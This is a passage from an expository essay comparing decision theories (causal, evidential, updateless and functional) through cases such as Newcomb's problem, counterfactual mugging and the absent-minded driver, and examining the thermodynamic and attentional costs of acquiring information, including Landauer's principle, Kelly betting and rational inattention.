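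Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes instead to judge a decision theory by how much people would earn if a policy-maker could get all of them to adopt it. Let Δ be the amount by which adopting causal rather than evidential decision theory raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. Adopting causal decision theory gains each person $1,000 and costs an expected Δ × $1,000,000, so it pays only if Δ is below 0.001. A predictor who relies on age, sex and education wouldn't notice the change, so Δ would be zero. One-boxers might still be much richer than two-boxers in such a population, but converting a two-boxer to one-boxing would only cost him $1,000. If the predictor can detect how people reason, Δ may be close to 1, in which case people would earn far more by adopting evidential decision theory.

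This method is useful for separating correlation from the effect of a theory, but it scores a choice that people make before the prediction. Causalists already agree that, at that stage, it is worth paying to commit to taking one box. They deny only that this is a reason to leave $1,000 behind after the prediction has been made.

Neal thinks the dispute has lasted 57 years because people argue about it too abstractly. He describes predictors that could exist now, which sort people into categories and look up what each category usually does, and he argues that taking both boxes is clearly right in these cases. He also shows that such cases need careful construction. In one story from the literature, a philosophy student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But she knows that the predictor asked only whether she studied philosophy, and that nearly all philosophy students take both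 boxes. She could have worked out that the opaque box was empty, so an evidential agent in her place would also have taken both.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Lê Nguyên Hoang, 2020) makes this point more generally. In its version of the problem, the predictor works out how likely the player is to take one box and fills the opaque box with that probability. If the player thinks the predictor knows no more about her decision than she does, her choice gives her no new evidence about the box, so even evidential reasoning favours taking both. It favours taking one only if she thinks the predictor knows much more than she does.

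Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious in the same way as the original, participants can't tell which of the two they are, and a causal agent should take one box. Suppose a participant thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and cares what the original receives. Taking one box then costs an expected $500 and gains an expected $500,000, because the simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box. On this view, causal agents also receive the $1,000,000 when prediction is nearly perfect, but the conclusion depends on a contested theory of consciousness.

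### Paying for an empty box

A causal agent never loses money in Newcomb's problem, but it can in a sale designed by Oesterheld and Conitzer. A buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2, respectively. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so a causal agent buys a box. But whichever box he buys contains $3 only 25% of the time, so he loses $0.25 on average, and he agrees with this figure once he has paid.

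To make the loss certain, the seller adds an offer on Monday, between her prediction on Sunday and the sale on Tuesday. She will cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to declining the boxes, and he knows that he will buy one. He treats that future purchase like any other fact about the world, expects to lose $0.25 on it, and pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both this offer and the boxes.

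Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies a causalist might make. One is that nobody could predict the buyer well enough, but the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If the seller is right 51% of the time and puts $2.02 in the boxes, the buyer expects to gain at least a cent but loses about a cent on average. People are often this predictable. By October 2020, a rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. Choosing by coin toss would protect the buyer, but a causal agent has no reason to toss a coin unless it is indifferent between the boxes, and a seller who sees the buyer take out a coin could empty them.

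Another reply is that agents may reasonably want different things at different times. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to bind itself to one box, and afterwards it takes both. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent wants to commit to one box before it looks and prefers both once it has looked. In each case something happens in between, such as the agent losing its influence over the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday.

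Causalists could also change their theory. If the buyer judged whole plans on Monday, he would refuse to pay the $0.20, because buying nothing on either day is better. But he would still buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average. If he instead used a set of probabilities and judged each purchase by its worst case, as an infra-Bayesian agent does, he would buy neither box but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This repair seems more promising, but it gives up the single prior that defines a Bayesian agent. Evidential agents with the same information as the causal buyer already decline to buy, so the sale defeats orthodox causal decision theory but not every Bayesian agent.

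An evidential agent can waste money too. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a prisoner whose captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a red or green light. The light is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will make the same choice each time.

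If the prisoner sees red and doesn't pay, he should think torture is 90% likely. If he pays, the light he sees may be one he has already rigged, so it is weaker evidence. In a version where he can tell the two lights apart by their brightness, but doesn't know which came first, paying lowers the probability to about 86.7%. An evidential agent that minds torture enough will therefore pay. But paying has no effect on the coin, and prisoners who pay are tortured as often as those who don't and end up poorer. The argument from riches therefore now counts against evidential decision theory.

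Hoang proves that an agent that reasons this way can't always approve of its own choices. Suppose a predictor knows the probability the agent assigns to choosing each of ten boxes, and puts the reward in the first box whose probability is 10% or less. The agent can work out which box this is, yet it must be at least 90% sure that it will choose another. The result applies to every agent that is uncertain about its own decision, so it doesn't favour any particular rival. AIXI avoids this problem only because its environments can't react to its uncertainty about its own acts.

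### Choosing a policy or an act

Counterfactual mugging does test updating. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, so it can't sign a contract in advance.

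| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the agent has updated on tails, heads has probability zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that both causal and evidential agents refuse. Agents that follow updateless decision theory pay, because they pick the policy with the highest expected utility under their prior and then carry it out.

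In ordinary problems, such as the machine game, these two ways of choosing give the same result, because the reward after each observation depends only on the act that follows it. In counterfactual mugging, the reward on heads depends on what the agent does on tails. If r is the reward and π(tails) is the act that the policy assigns to tails, the expected reward is

0.5 × r(heads, π(tails)) + 0.5 × r(tails, π(tails)).

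An agent that updates on tails drops the first term, although its choice determines that term too.

In a symmetric version, the policy of paying wins on both results, so the loss doesn't depend on averaging over the coin. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 every time. An agent that cares only about the actual toss refuses and gets nothing. (An evidential agent might pay because its choice on heads is evidence of what it would do on tails. Omega can weaken this link by asking for $200 on tails.)

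This is a serious defeat for the method of updating first and then picking the best act. The two agents can have the same prior, meet the same predictor and choose between the same acts, and the rules of the game don't refer to any decision theory. But the winner can claim to be Bayesian too, because its policy has the highest average payoff under its prior, which is what Wald's theorem requires of a Bayesian rule. It can still update its beliefs, so that after tails it is certain of tails and bets accordingly. It only gives up using those beliefs to pick the act with the highest expected utility. Counterfactual mugging is a counterexample to Bayesian decision theory if the theory requires agents to pick acts that way, but the theory gives the right answer if it allows them to choose a policy instead.

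Choosing a policy also helps the evidential prisoner. Before he sees any light, torture is 50% likely under every policy, so he has no reason to plan on paying.

Paying is still odd. Nesov stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again and that heads never really happens, so the agent gives up $100 and gets nothing in return. LessWrong notes that one can read the slogan "rationalists should win" as advice to refuse.

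The case for paying also depends on the prior, unlike the case for refusing. One reader of Nesov's essay invented No-mega, a predictor that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet either No-mega, with probability p, or Omega, paying has the higher expected value only if p is below about one third. Once Omega appears, an agent that updates can ignore No-mega, but one that chooses a policy must still count the money that refusing would have earned from No-mega. Another reader asked why anyone should act on an old prior after learning more. Defenders of paying therefore need to say which prior the agent should use, and from what point in its life.

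In the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, plans and later choices can conflict even without a predictor. A driver will pass two identical exits, and at each he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he averages 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3. Always leaving earns 0 and always driving on earns 1, but randomising separately at each exit is not a mixture of these two policies, so the usual argument against randomising doesn't apply. A driver following the best plan who reaches an exit is 60% confident that it is the first. If he now recalculates as though he were choosing p for both exits, he prefers 1/3, and drivers who use 1/3 average only 1.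 But if he treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, leaving and driving on are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defended this second calculation, also in 1997. On their view, the driver can update his beliefs when he reaches an exit and still keep to the best plan.

### Functional decision theory

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another AI researcher, proposed functional decision theory, which was meant to do better than both causal and evidential decision theory. Levinstein, who defended the theory with Soares in 2020, explains it in work with Isaacs. An agent that follows it considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer or another. The procedure is an abstract object, like a computer program, that more than one system can run. If a predictor forecasts the agent's act by running the same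 procedure, a different answer would change both the forecast and the act.

The formula has the same form as the causal one, but the predictor's forecast now counts as something the agent can influence. So the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It also declines both of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes, and it doesn't pay the captors to rig the light, because its procedure doesn't influence their coin. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such an agent does at least as well as causal and evidential agents in every fair problem. A problem is fair, in their sense, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem.

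The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once and in secret. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay and usually leaves people who won't alone, so a functional agent refuses to pay. Schwarz considers this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

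Schwarz adds that among people who face the blackmailer, those who pay do far better, but over a lifetime those who refuse may do better, because they seldom face him. The lifetime result depends on his accuracy. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and he misjudges 1% of payers and 1% of refusers. Refusers then lose $10,000 on average and payers lose 99 cents, so refusing is the better policy only if his error rate is below about one in a million. Schwarz also thinks a designer could get the benefits of refusing by building a causal agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in.

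In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So he has children, and his life is worse than a causal agent's. This seems a stronger objection than the blackmail case, since the man's own choice can't affect whether he was born.

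Schwarz's technical complaint is that the theory lacks a rule for its central calculation, in which an agent supposes that a mathematical function gives an answer it doesn't in fact give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a supposition, including that the opaque box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that working out what would follow is an open problem. Until someone solves it, the theory's claims about earnings rest on cases where the answer seems obvious.

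One defender answered that the blackmail victim can't rule out being only a possibility in the blackmailer's calculations. Schwarz replied that he is certain he is real. Neal's causal agent takes one box because of a similar doubt, but Neal invokes that doubt only when the predictor actually simulates a conscious person.

### A rock that earns $9

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* presents a counterexample to logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories that includes functional decision theory. Two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, both players get what they named, and otherwise both get nothing. An LDT agent playing against a rock with "$9" painted on it does best by naming $1, so the rock gets $9. When two LDT agents play each other, neither can average more than $5, because the game is symmetrical. The rock therefore earns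 more against an LDT agent than another LDT agent would.

The essay extends this to any agent, X, by showing that there is always some problem in which a rock earns more than X. If X always names $1 against the rock, then the rock gets $9 when playing against X, while a copy of X averages at most $5. If X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, then X averages less than $1 in that game, while a rock marked "$1" always gets $1.

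Some readers objected that the opponent gives in to a natural rock but would punish an agent that turned itself into one, so the payoffs depend on more than what the player does. The essay's author replied that playing against a copy of oneself is a reasonable problem for any theory to handle. But in the general argument, the opponent is chosen according to how X behaves, so, like Skalse's boxes, the argument gives no reason to prefer a rock to a Bayesian agent. Another proposed answer is for the logical agent to name $1 against the rock with a probability just under 5/9 and otherwise ask for more. The rock then averages less than $5, and nobody gains by imitating it. But the logical agent averages less than 56 cents against an existing rock, when it could have had a dollar by always naming $1.

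## What does it cost to acquire mutual information with the environment?

In the machine game, an agent charged 0.35 to read the signal did worse than one that guessed blindly. Whether gathering information is worthwhile therefore depends on the charge. The minimum energy physically needed to acquire information is far too small to affect most decisions. Economists have studied a much larger burden, the attention that people need to take information in.

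### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is. If it gives the possibilities probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p.

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. An agent that thinks the two types of machine equally likely has an entropy of 1 bit, which would fall to 0 if it became certain of the type. If signals are right 80% of the time, then after either signal the agent gives one type a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, so its entropy is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. Mutual information is the average fall in entropy, here 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, or a little more than a quarter of what a perfect signal would provide.

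A particular signal can also make an agent less certain. The agent with the 0.9 prior starts with an entropy of 0.469 bits. An "A" signal lowers this to 0.179 bits, but a "B" signal raises it to 0.890 because it gives the agent a reason to doubt its prior. The expected entropy after the signal is 0.364 bits, so the same signal gives this agent an average of 0.105 bits of information.

The mutual information between two variables X and Y is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. This formula is symmetric in X and Y, so the signal carries as much information about the type as the type does about the signal.

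### An argument from the second law

Yudkowsky uses mutual information to argue that every successful reasoner must be at least partly Bayesian. He claims that a mind cannot come to match its surroundings without interacting with them and doing thermodynamic work. He infers that anything that reliably reaches true beliefs must process evidence in a roughly Bayesian way. If he is right, any rival that beat a Bayesian agent would also be an approximate Bayesian.

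Read the Sequences' *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* begins its argument for the first claim with Liouville's theorem. A closed system's phase space contains every combination of positions and momenta its particles could have. Under the theorem, a region of this space keeps the same volume as the system evolves, so no physical process can squeeze four possible states of the whole system into one. A process can narrow one part's range of states only by widening another's, as a refrigerator cools food by heating the kitchen.

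Suppose some water has four possible states, and a demon's memory also has four, each matching one state of the water. The water and the memory have 2 bits of entropy each, but the pair has only 2 bits in total because they share 2 bits of mutual information. The demon can use its knowledge to put the water into a single state. The water's entropy then falls to 0, but the memory still has 2 bits, so the total hasn't changed.

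In the 19th century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that could make one side of a box hot and the other cold by letting fast molecules through a gate in one direction and slow ones in the other. If the demon could learn about the molecules without interacting with them or doing work, it could turn warm water into ice and electricity forever, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

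Yudkowsky is right that acquiring mutual information with the environment requires interacting with it, if indirect interaction counts. Someone can learn about a distant fire from a newspaper. Animals may be born with expectations that fit their surroundings, but only because those surroundings killed many animals with worse expectations. Yudkowsky's claim about work needs to be stated more carefully.

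### Does observation itself cost work?

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard described an engine that runs on one bit of information. A box contains a single molecule, and a partition divides the box in half. The demon finds out which half the molecule is in and attaches a weight to the partition, so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition aside. The molecule takes in heat from the surroundings and does up to kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If nothing else in the cycle used energy, the demon could repeat it and convert heat into work without limit.

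Szilard thought that the measurement must offset this work, and Léon Brillouin argued the same in 1951. Popular accounts still often say that observing something must use energy. But in 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, instead identified an energy requirement for erasing memory. Resetting a memory to 0 when it might hold either 0 or 1 turns two possible states into one. The surroundings must take up the lost entropy, which normally means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit.

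Measurement need not merge any states. Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that copying unknown data into a blank memory is reversible, because subtracting the original from the copy restores the blank memory. A suitable device can therefore measure while wasting as little energy as we like, if it works slowly enough. Maxwell's demon must dissipate energy later, when it clears its memory for the next cycle. An agent with plenty of blank memory could in principle keep observing with almost no dissipation until the memory was full.

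Yudkowsky mentions this view but calls the choice between measurement and erasure "a matter of words and perspective". Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, give a more precise answer. They prove that neither step has a minimum cost of its own, but that the two together satisfy

work to measure + work to erase ≥ kT × I,

where I is the mutual information in nats. In their example, the memory is a box with two chambers that holds one particle. The particle's chamber records a 0 or a 1, and the memory starts at 0. The table gives the average work for an error-free measurement of something equally likely to be 0 or 1, in units of kT.

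| Share of the box used for 0 | Work to measure | Work to erase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2/3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 4/5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 9/10 | 1.10 | −0.41 | 0.69 |

With unequal chambers, erasing a 1 moves the particle from the small chamber to the large one, and its expansion supplies some of the work. Recording a 1 takes more work because it compresses the particle into the small chamber. The memory's design thus determines which step requires work, but no design reduces the total.

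For a signal that is right 80% of the time, the minimum total energy for measuring and erasing is 0.278 times Landauer's figure, or about 8 × 10⁻²² joules. The record of the signal has a full bit of entropy, since "A" and "B" are equally common, so erasing it from a memory with equal chambers still takes 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In principle, the device can recover the difference while measuring, because the signal's errors partly randomise the memory, which is the reverse of erasing it.

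### Measuring the bound

Landauer's bound is so small that nobody tested it directly for about fifty years. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, built a one-bit memory from a single particle that could sit in either of two wells. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released approached the bound.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, added a control. They tracked a particle 200 nanometres wide with a camera and used electric forces to imitate two wells with a barrier between them. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells towards one side, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. The control left out the tilt, so the particle could end up on either side and no information was lost. For very slow cycles, erasure took an estimated 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work,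 compared with a predicted minimum of 0.693 kT, and the control took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Some individual erasures took less than the minimum, which applies only to the average.

*Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential* (Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2016) reports a later experiment in which one well was twice as large as the other. Erasing to the larger well took 0.25 ± 0.07 kT of work. Sagawa and Ueda's formula gives 0.35 kT, before a small correction for the way the equipment imitated the wells. The experiment confirms that erasure can take less work than Landauer's figure, but it didn't measure the work of recording the bit, so it doesn't test the bound on the total work of recording and erasure.

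Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, ran the cycle in the other direction, from information to work. A detector found which of two tiny metal islands held an extra electron, and a voltage trapped it there. As the voltage slowly returned to its starting value, the electron took in heat from its surroundings. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 75% of kT ln 2 per cycle. Without the measurement, it would have used 1.55 times kT ln 2 per cycle.

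These figures leave out the far larger amount of energy used by the cameras, detectors and computers. The philosopher John Norton argues that such omissions hide the real minimum. At the scale of molecules, random thermal motion can push any process backwards. He calculates that a device must create about 3k of entropy (k × ln 20), more than four times Landauer's k ln 2, for a step to have odds of 20 to 1 of ending in its final state rather than its initial one. If he is right, no molecular device can measure reliably while creating almost no entropy. Bennett's slow devices avoid most of the waste by drifting backwards as often as forwards, so they need an extra push to be sure of finishing.

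Norton and John Earman had earlier questioned whether Landauer's principle explains anything. If it follows from the second law, it can't be an independent reason to think the demon will fail, and if it doesn't, it needs some other proof. Bennett considers this the best objection and grants that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but he still finds it useful for identifying which step produces the compensating entropy. Earman and Norton also described a demon that never explicitly erases anything. It runs one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and each routine ends by resetting a memory whose contents are known. Bennett replies that both routines lead back to the same first step, so the record of which one ran is lost there. Whether measurement or erasure produces the entropy is still disputed, and the title of *Maxwell's Demon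 Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes it to measurement, as Szilard did.

None of this makes much difference to an agent deciding whether to look at a signal. Even Norton's 3k comes to about 10⁻²⁰ joules at room temperature. At the theoretical minimum, a kilowatt-hour would supply enough energy for more than 10²⁷ readings of the 80% signal. Jun and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the most energy-efficient switching operations in computing used about 1,000 kT, so real devices used far more than the minimum.

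### Must a successful agent be Bayesian?

Yudkowsky's second claim doesn't follow from the first, even if he is right about work. In the machine game, "follow the signal" and "contradict the signal" both produce guesses with 0.278 bits of mutual information with the type, but the first earns 0.8 and the second earns 0.2. The second law limits how closely an agent's guesses can depend on the machine, but it doesn't distinguish the best use of a signal from the worst. A wire from the signal to a lamp marked "A" or "B" could carry out either rule without a prior.

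Yudkowsky requires only some Bayesian structure somewhere in the process, and Bayes' theorem does recommend following the signal for priors between 0.2 and 0.8. But this requirement is so weak that Grünwald and Langford's penalised rule and Thompson sampling also meet it, since both learn from evidence. So it gives no reason to expect an exact Bayesian agent to earn more than either of them.

A closer connection between physics and learning comes from engines that extract work from a sequence of symbols. Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020), in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, show that an efficient engine of this kind must contain a model of its source. If the symbols are 0s and 1s, the work it extracts from a sequence, in units of kT, is

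ln(probability the model gave the sequence) + (number of symbols) × ln 2.

The engine whose model gave the data the highest probability therefore extracts the most work from them. After four 1s in a row, an engine whose model gave each 1 a probability of 0.5 has extracted no work, one whose model gave each a probability of 0.9 has extracted 2.35 kT, and one whose model gave each a probability of 1 has extracted 2.77 kT.

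This is maximum likelihood, which uses no prior. If the next symbol is 0, the engine that was certain of 1s has an unlimited loss. Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024) call this thermodynamic overfitting in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*. With enough memory, the best engine for the training data stores that data and assigns no probability to anything else. When the researchers add a complexity penalty derived from physical constraints on the engine, its probabilities change by Bayesian updating and it does better on new data. This supports a version of Yudkowsky's second claim, but only for engines that harvest work from a source they cannot influence.

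If an agent's actions affect what it observes, the best predictor may not extract the most work. *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that repeatedly sends a symbol to its environment and gets one back. The agent can extract work by turning a predictable symbol into a random one, so it extracts the most when it can predict the symbols it receives but not the ones it sends. Its work per round, in units of kT ln 2, is its uncertainty about the symbol it sends minus its uncertainty about the symbol it receives, both in bits and given its memory. In the paper's example, sending 0 always brings back 0, and sending 1 brings back 0 or 1 with equal probability.

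| Policy | Uncertainty about the act | Uncertainty about the reply | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send 0 half the time and forget each act | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Send 0 about 71% of the time and forget each act | 0.872 | 0.601 | 0.272 |
| Send 0 about 71% of the time and remember each act | 0 | 0.293 | −0.293 |

No policy can do better than 0.272. An agent that remembers its acts predicts the replies better, but its own acts are no longer random to it, so it can't extract work from them. An agent can therefore lose reward by remembering everything that would help it predict. This doesn't defeat a Bayesian agent, because it would choose the third policy if it wanted to maximise work.

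### What free information is worth

If information costs nothing, a Bayesian agent never expects to lose by getting it. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967. Let e be a possible observation and EU(a|e) the expected utility of act a after that observation. An agent that acts without looking has to choose one act for every case, so the best it can expect is

max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a|e).

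An agent that looks first can choose a different act after each observation, and expects

Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a|e).

After each observation, the best act is at least as good as the act the first agent chose. This stays true when we average over the observations, so the second figure is at least as large as the first. The two are equal only if one act is among the best after every possible observation. The agent with the 0.9 prior guesses A whatever it sees, so the signal didn't raise its expected reward.

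The theorem concerns the agent's own expectation. If the agent believes the signal is right 80% of the time but the signal is right only 40%, the agent will follow it and average 0.4, when it could have averaged 0.5 by ignoring the signal. The proof also assumes that looking doesn't change the states or payoffs. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that picks its act after updating would do better on average if it never learned how the coin had landed, because it would then agree to pay.

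Some rivals can lose by looking even in ordinary problems. Suppose an agent can bet $1 on heads with a fair coin and win $1.10 if it is right. A second coin has an unknown bias, and the agent allows every probability of heads for it from 0 to 1. Before the bet, someone offers to say whether the two coins landed the same way up. If they match, the probability that the fair coin shows heads becomes whatever the second coin's bias is, which could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that always plans for the worst case from the present moment on now declines the bet, and it declines if the coins don't match as well. The free information has cost it an expected 5 cents. A Bayesian agent with a single, even prior for the second coin's bias still gives heads a probability of one half, and takes the bet. (The infra-Bayesian updating rule prevents this loss.)

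### Betting and control

Mutual information has an exact value in a problem that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, solved in 1956. A gambler bets on the type of one machine after another at even odds and can stake any fraction of its money each time. The types are equally common and the signal is right 80% of the time. If the gambler always backs the signal with a fraction f of its money, the average growth rate is

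0.8 × log₂(1 + f) + 0.2 × log₂(1 − f),

measured in doublings per round. This is highest when f is 0.6. The gambler's money is then multiplied by 1.6 after a win and 0.4 after a loss, and it grows by 0.278 doublings a round. Without the signal, the best growth rate is zero. The improvement equals the signal's mutual information with the type.

Szilard's engine produces the same numbers. If the demon is only 80% sure which half contains the molecule, it should move the partition until that side has 80% of the box. If the demon is right, the molecule's space grows to 1.6 times its original size, and if it is wrong, the space shrinks to 0.4 times. On average, the demon extracts 0.278 times kT ln 2 of work.

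The signal also helps the agent with the 0.9 prior, although it didn't improve that agent's guesses. If nine machines in ten really are type A, the agent's best growth rate at even odds is 0.531 without the signal and 0.636 with it. The gain of 0.105 again equals the mutual information. The agent still backs A every time, but it stakes more after an "A" signal than after a "B".

False beliefs reduce the growth rate by their relative entropy from the truth. A gambler that thinks the signal is right 90% of the time will stake 80% of its money, and its money will grow by only 0.214 doublings a round.

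A Bayesian agent that values every dollar equally stakes everything in every round, because this multiplies its expected money by 1.6 each round, compared with 1.36 for Kelly's bets. After 100 rounds, it has only about a one in five billion chance of having any money left, while the Kelly gambler has typically multiplied its money by about 235 million. So the Kelly gambler finishes ahead in almost every run, with the same information and the same bets available. But a Bayesian agent whose utility is the logarithm of its money makes exactly Kelly's bets. The result is therefore a strong argument against valuing every dollar equally in long series of such bets, but not against maximising expected utility.

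Information can also help an agent control what happens. In 2004 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a bound on how much a controller can reduce the entropy of a system:

reduction in entropy ≤ the most that any blind controller could achieve + I,

where I is the mutual information between the controller's act and the system's initial state. The blind term is necessary because some systems become more orderly without any help from information. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom.

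Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can choose whether to flip it. If the controller acts blindly, the switch's entropy stays at 1 bit. If it has a signal that is right 80% of the time and flips the switch whenever the signal reads "up", the switch ends up down 80% of the time. Its entropy falls to 0.722 bits, a reduction of 0.278 bits, which is the most the bound allows. A controller that flipped the switch only when the signal read "down" would reduce the entropy by the same amount but leave the switch up 80% of the time. Like the second law, the bound applies to any controller, however well it uses its information.

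### Paying for attention

For people, the main cost of information is usually the time and effort of attending to it. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory of rational inattention, in which an agent chooses how closely to observe the world and incurs a cost proportional to the mutual information it acquires. The agent can design any signal, including one that is accurate about some matters and vague about others.

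Suppose two states are equally likely, a correct guess earns 1, and information costs λ per nat. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the best choices in such problems follow a version of the logit formula, which economists already used to describe choices that look partly random. In this case, the best accuracy is

e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ)).

With a price of 0.5 per nat, this is about 88%.

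| Accuracy of the guess | Information in nats | Cost | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.096 | 0.704 |
| 88% | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| 100% (full information) | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.653 |

Going from 88% to certainty would add 0.12 to the expected reward, but the extra information needed would subtract another 0.18. An agent that insisted on certainty would therefore lose to one that accepted some errors. A Bayesian agent that includes the deduction for information in its expected utility chooses 88%, so this isn't a defeat for the theory. At the same rate of deduction, the agent with the 0.9 prior acquires no information, because its confidence is already above 88%.

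In 2023 Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh published laboratory tests of these ideas. Their subjects looked at screens of red and blue balls and earned more if they judged the numbers correctly. Subjects were more attentive when the prize was larger, as rational inattention predicts, but their accuracy generally rose less with the prize than it would if the cost of attention were proportional to mutual information. Under that cost, doubling the prize in the example above would raise accuracy from 88% to 98%.

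The formula also leaves out how similar the states look. It implies that, when two possibilities are equally likely, telling 49 red balls from 51 costs no more than telling 1 from 99, which is clearly false of human eyesight. A generalised cost function fitted Dean and Neligh's data best. It lets accuracy respond more flexibly to incentives and allows some states to be harder to tell apart than others. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford have proposed a cost that depends on how well the agent distinguishes neighbouring states, so accuracy rises gradually as the states become less alike.

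Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz instead require that two independent observations of the same kind cost twice as much as one. Mutual information breaks this rule because the second observation partly repeats the first. Two independent 80% signals carry 0.461 bits about the machine's type, less than the 0.556 bits that would be twice what one carries, so an agent paying by the bit pays less for the second signal. Under their cost function, the second signal costs as much as the first, and certainty is infinitely expensive. This seems to better describe a laboratory that pays for each test, while Sims's cost may suit an agent that can design its own signal.

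The choice of cost function affects how much an agent should observe, but a Bayesian agent can account for any cost function it knows. All of these models assume that the agent can work out which signal is best without using any resources, though this calculation may take more resources than acquiring the signal.

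## Can an agent with limited computation outperform an ideal Bayesian?

A calculation, like a signal, can use up more reward than it adds. An ideal Bayesian agent avoids this problem because its calculations take no time or resources. Whether an agent with limited computation can outperform it depends on whether the comparison lets the ideal agent keep that advantage, and on whether other agents react to the limited agent's constraint.

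### When calculation is free

Suppose the ideal agent and a rival have the same prior, observations and available acts, and nobody else responds to how they choose. The rival can be any program, including one that forgets things or acts at random. By the convexity argument, its expected reward after any observation can't exceed that of the best act, which the ideal agent takes, so the rival's total expected reward can't be higher either. *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis* (Icard, 2014) likewise defines an optimal agent as one that never takes an act when another has a higher expected utility given what it has observed.

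In the machine game with an even prior, therefore, no program has an expected reward above 0.8, although a wire from the signal to a lamp can achieve the same. The argument covers only expected reward under the shared prior. If the agents' assumptions are false, an agent with limited computation can earn more in practice, as Grünwald and Langford's penalised rule does. But that rule earns more because it doesn't rely on a false assumption about noise, and an ideal agent could follow it too.

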